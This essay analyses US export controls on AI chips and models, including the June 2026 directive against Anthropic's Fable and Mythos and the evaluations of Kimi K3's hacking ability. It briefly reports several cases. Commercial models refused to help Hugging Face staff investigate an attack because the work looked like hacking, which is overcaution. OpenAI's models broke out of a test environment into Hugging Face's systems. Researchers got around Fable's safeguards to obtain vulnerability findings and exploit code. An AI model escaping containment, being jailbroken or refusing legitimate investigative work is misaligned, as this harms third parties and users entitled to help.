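Another argument is that restrictions push Chinese engineers to get more out of fewer chips. For example, DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 limits. However, American companies can use the same techniques on far more chips, particularly when DeepSeek publishes them. Greater efficiency is a bigger problem for a fixed threshold, because a company can train a better model on 760 H100s as methods improve. BIS will have to keep lowering the limit if it wants to restrict the same capabilities.

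The argument I'd expect to matter most over a longer period is that every sale Nvidia loses in China helps Huawei.

According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the November rule. Some of those customers may turn to Chinese suppliers. Sales give Huawei money for research, and customers such as DeepSeek find faults in its chips and write software that makes the chips more useful to everyone else.

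For now, though, Huawei seems to be limited more by its chip supply than by demand. Extra demand cannot quickly raise production, partly because separate US controls restrict access to chipmaking equipment. Allowing more Nvidia sales would take some business from Huawei, but it would also give Chinese labs more computing power immediately. BIS accepted some of that tradeoff when it relaxed its policy on H200-class chips in January 2026.

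The controls pushed some Chinese AI work into data centres in other countries, where it still depended on American hardware. Chinese companies rented chips in Southeast Asia largely because they could not buy them for use at home. The controls have probably also slowed Chinese AI development, since Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and Chinese companies have paid heavily for computing power abroad. Nobody can observe how much Chinese labs would have built without the controls.

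The controls are harder to credit with creating a rival supply chain. The Chinese government was already spending heavily on domestic chips before 2022, so some version of Huawei's AI business would probably exist without them. The controls gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have preferred Nvidia, but also restricted its access to the equipment it needed to serve them.

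## Whether AI models and their developers can move out of reach of US rules

A finished AI model is a computer file, so it can cross a border as easily as a cipher could in the 1990s. Offshore cryptographers also relied on Americans' freedom to import their work and on publicly available knowledge of cryptography. Americans can freely download the models that Chinese labs publish, but the knowledge needed to build the best models is only partly public.

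### The control on model weights

The US government first put AI model weights under export control in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity?* Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could still send these weights to most of the world under an exception, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

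The classification excluded open-weight models and closed models weaker than the best open ones. An American lab could therefore post its weights from California for anyone to download, unlike a programmer with strong encryption code in the 1990s.

The classification also came with its own foreign direct product rule, which covered certain model weights that developers produced abroad on chips made with US technology. If a lab had moved from San Francisco to Zurich and trained a new model on Nvidia chips, the model's weights might still have been subject to US export controls.

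After the May 2025 decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, 4E091 remained in the regulations but went unused until BIS formally removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. In the meantime, the Commerce Department had restricted two models by another means.

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic, an American AI company, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

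On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it gave any foreign person access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. The requirement covered foreigners abroad, foreigners in the United States who were not permanent residents, and Anthropic's foreign employees. OpenBSD had kept Americans away from its cryptography so that US law would not apply to it, but Anthropic was subject to US law and had to keep foreigners away from its models.

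Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models worldwide. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that other public models could already do what the Amazon researchers had made Fable do. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including its own smaller model, Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI.

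This was the old foreign-availability argument, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in making it. But nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts said something similar in an open letter, according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. On the government's side, former White House AI adviser David Sacks said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

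A second letter, on 26 June, let certain trusted partners use Mythos again. It also exempted foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic from the Mythos restriction. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also promised government evaluators expanded early access to future models.

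In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), Michael Aaron Cody sees the reversal as a sign that Washington could not sustain the restriction while similar models remained available. Their availability may have weakened the government's case, but the shutdown took only hours to carry out, and it ended after 18 days with Anthropic making changes the government wanted. The episode looks more like hard bargaining than an escape from the control.

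### Whether using a model is an export

The directive's legal basis was weaker. Commerce cited its power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a regulation meant to keep American products from military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

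A more basic difficulty is that Fable's users never receive the model. They send prompts over the internet and get answers back, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes compiled programs, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them.

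Users can copy a model's abilities through *distillation*, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Commerce could raise this in reply, but people can also recover source code from a compiled program, and the regulations don't treat that possibility as a release.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government. He argues that some answers might be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to develop hacking tools that the regulations cover. This would justify blocking those answers, but to justify cutting off all foreign users, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block such answers.

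The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls.

The law is clearer about model weights. Rozenshtein considers them the best fit for export controls, and giving a foreign employee direct access to them probably counts as a release.

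### The argument from encryption

The comparison with encryption predates these models. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested that governments might control AI much as they had controlled cryptography, since both consisted of algorithms that ran on general-purpose hardware and had many legitimate uses. The June directive revived the comparison. Cody argues that officials could not contain published mathematics in the 1990s and cannot contain a trained model now, because it is a file that crosses borders in seconds. Woodward and Rogoyski also consider the encryption controls a failure.

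The first of two problems with applying this to Fable is that a programmer like Kjeldaas could rebuild a cipher from its published design, but no description of Fable would let him rebuild the model. Gretzinger notes in *The Chip, Not the Code* that the basic architecture of these models is public, but the computing power to train them is still scarce. Labs also keep their training data and many of their methods secret. The 2018 assumption about general-purpose hardware now looks wrong, at least for training.

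The second problem is that Cody's point about files applies only to people who have the file. Anthropic did not release Fable's weights, so a single letter could end access everywhere.

Open-weight models from labs outside the United States are a close parallel to foreign cryptography, because anyone can copy them and Americans can use them. *Because We Can* (Weeraman, 2026) compares OpenBSD with the French lab Mistral and the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, whose weights "no export letter can recall" once people have downloaded them.

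Distillation is the closest AI equivalent to rewriting a cipher from a description, and it may weaken the protection that secrecy gives a hosted model. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, US officials accused the company of distilling Fable. Moonshot denied this, and Just Security calls the accusation technically weak. The dates support that view. Fable had been available for about 18 days before the release, three before the shutdown and fifteen after it. That is very little time to collect Fable's answers, train a model of Kimi K3's size on them and prepare it for release.

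### How far behind Kimi K3 was

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot planned to publish them all by 27 July. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model's hacking ability beforehand and published a joint assessment on 23 July. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results.

One test used 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The worst outcome for a victim is "arbitrary code execution", which lets an attacker run any program. The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

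| | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| V8 vulnerabilities taken as far as arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | about 20 |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent overall on the V8 test, which gives credit for partial progress, compared with 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model.

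The network test suggests a shorter lag behind models already in wide use. According to Cody, the UK institute had earlier found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack of this kind once in ten attempts. Kimi K3 did the same. One success in ten is weak evidence for ranking two models, but it suggests that by July an open-weight model could do roughly what a leading American model could do in June, when Commerce wrote to Anthropic.

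The evaluators also switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Ordinary customers cannot do that. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and anyone with the weights can retrain the model to remove safeguards. For a criminal choosing between Kimi K3 and a closed model, the practical gap was therefore probably smaller than it appears in the table.

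### Importing Chinese models

American companies have adopted Chinese open-weight models much as they once adopted foreign encryption. The Record reported in November 2026 that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor were among the users (*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*).

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. The direction of change is hard to dismiss, even though the figures are a poor guide to the whole market. People who choose OpenRouter are those most willing to switch between models, and the figures leave out everyone who goes straight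 to ChatGPT or Claude.

Users choose foreign models partly for their price and ease of customisation, but American safeguards can also push users towards them. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Weeraman writes that when Hugging Face's staff investigated the attack, commercial models refused to help because the work looked like hacking. The staff finished the investigation with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own hardware.

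Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the June directive drove customers abroad. They point out that the Chinese lab Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after Anthropic received its letter and advertised the model as free of borders. But Z.ai must have trained the model well before the letter arrived, so the directive can explain only the sales pitch and perhaps the release date.

Americans may not remain free to import Chinese models. After Kimi K3 came out, US officials suggested ways to restrict access to them, including the unusual step of applying export controls to imports. In November, the Republican chairs of two House committees proposed barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models to replace them. Their plan would not restrict most private companies. A general ban would be fairly easy to enforce against large cloud providers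 but much harder against a company that already had the weights on its own machines.

The Chinese government could also cut off the supply. For now it encourages open models, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) treats the release of Kimi K3's weights as an example of that policy. If Beijing reversed the policy, foreigners would keep the copies they had, but an AI model can fall well behind within months, whereas a good cipher stays useful for many years. Users of imported models therefore depend more on their foreign suppliers than users of OpenBSD's ciphers did.

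### Moving a developer abroad

An American lab that only wants to publish its weights does not need to leave the United States, since US rules have not singled out open weights as they did encryption code. Labs that sell access to closed models have a reason to move if they fear another letter like the one Anthropic received.

Such a lab would first have to get its model out of the US, and sending weights from California to Switzerland is an export. With 4E091 gone, no listed control specifically covers weights, but Commerce showed in June that it can impose a licence requirement on a named company with immediate effect. A lab that announced its departure would risk such a requirement. The lab could instead leave the weights behind and train a new model abroad, at great expense and probably on American chips. If it moved to Singapore, it would also lose the exemption that lets US-headquartered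 companies receive advanced chips there without a licence.

AI developers can move out of reach of US rules more easily than model weights can. No rule restricts people who train AI models as broadly as the 1990s rules restricted helping foreigners with encryption. However, Americans still may not assist certain foreign military-intelligence services, and employees who take controlled technical information with them can break the law.

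According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading American labs are foreign-born. Some are citizens or permanent residents, whom the June directive did not affect, but a lasting ban on the others would give them a strong reason to work elsewhere. Rozenshtein expects that controls on weights would make it very difficult for American labs to secure foreign talent.

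There is no good evidence yet that export controls have caused such an exodus. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an 89 per cent fall since 2017 in the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States, but most of that period came before any control on models, and immigration policy and better jobs elsewhere could explain much of the fall. The June directive was in force too briefly to show what a lasting ban would do.

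RISC-V is a free, published specification of the basic instructions that a processor follows, and any company can use it to design chips. The foundation behind it moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 because some members worried about US trade restrictions. It has continued to operate from there, but the move mainly reassured foreign members, since the specification was already public and US rules generally exempt published information. American members were still subject to US law. In 2023, members of Congress pressed the government to restrict Americans' work with Chinese companies on RISC-V.

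Manus, a company that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. The Chinese government reviewed whether the sale complied with its export rules, and in April 2026 it ordered the companies to undo the deal. The case shows that a state may still claim technology developed on its territory after the company has left, especially if founders or staff have ties there, though it is not direct evidence about US law. An AI lab would be in a position much closer to that of Manus than to that of the RISC-V foundation, which only had to move a published document and a small organisation.

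### Controlling hardware or guaranteeing access

Gomes accepts that open weights resemble encryption and concludes that governments should control the hardware instead. Chips could carry tamper-resistant components that record large training runs and let an inspector verify that the owner has kept to agreed limits. This would avoid the hopeless task of recalling released weights, but it would not cover the many chips already in use, and China would have little reason to put the components in Huawei's chips. Smaller models also run on ordinary computers.

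Gomes acknowledges that governments could abuse the system too. A chip that an American official can switch off remotely would worry allies for the same reason the June directive did, so he proposes requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that people will get round any single measure, so it suggests combining limits on computing power for training with control over access to running models.

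Woodward and Rogoyski want the United States to negotiate guarantees of access with its allies. After the June shutdown, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. A guarantee would address that complaint if the allies believed it, but Woodward and Rogoyski's own example of satellite navigation suggests the allies might not. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe went on to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington.
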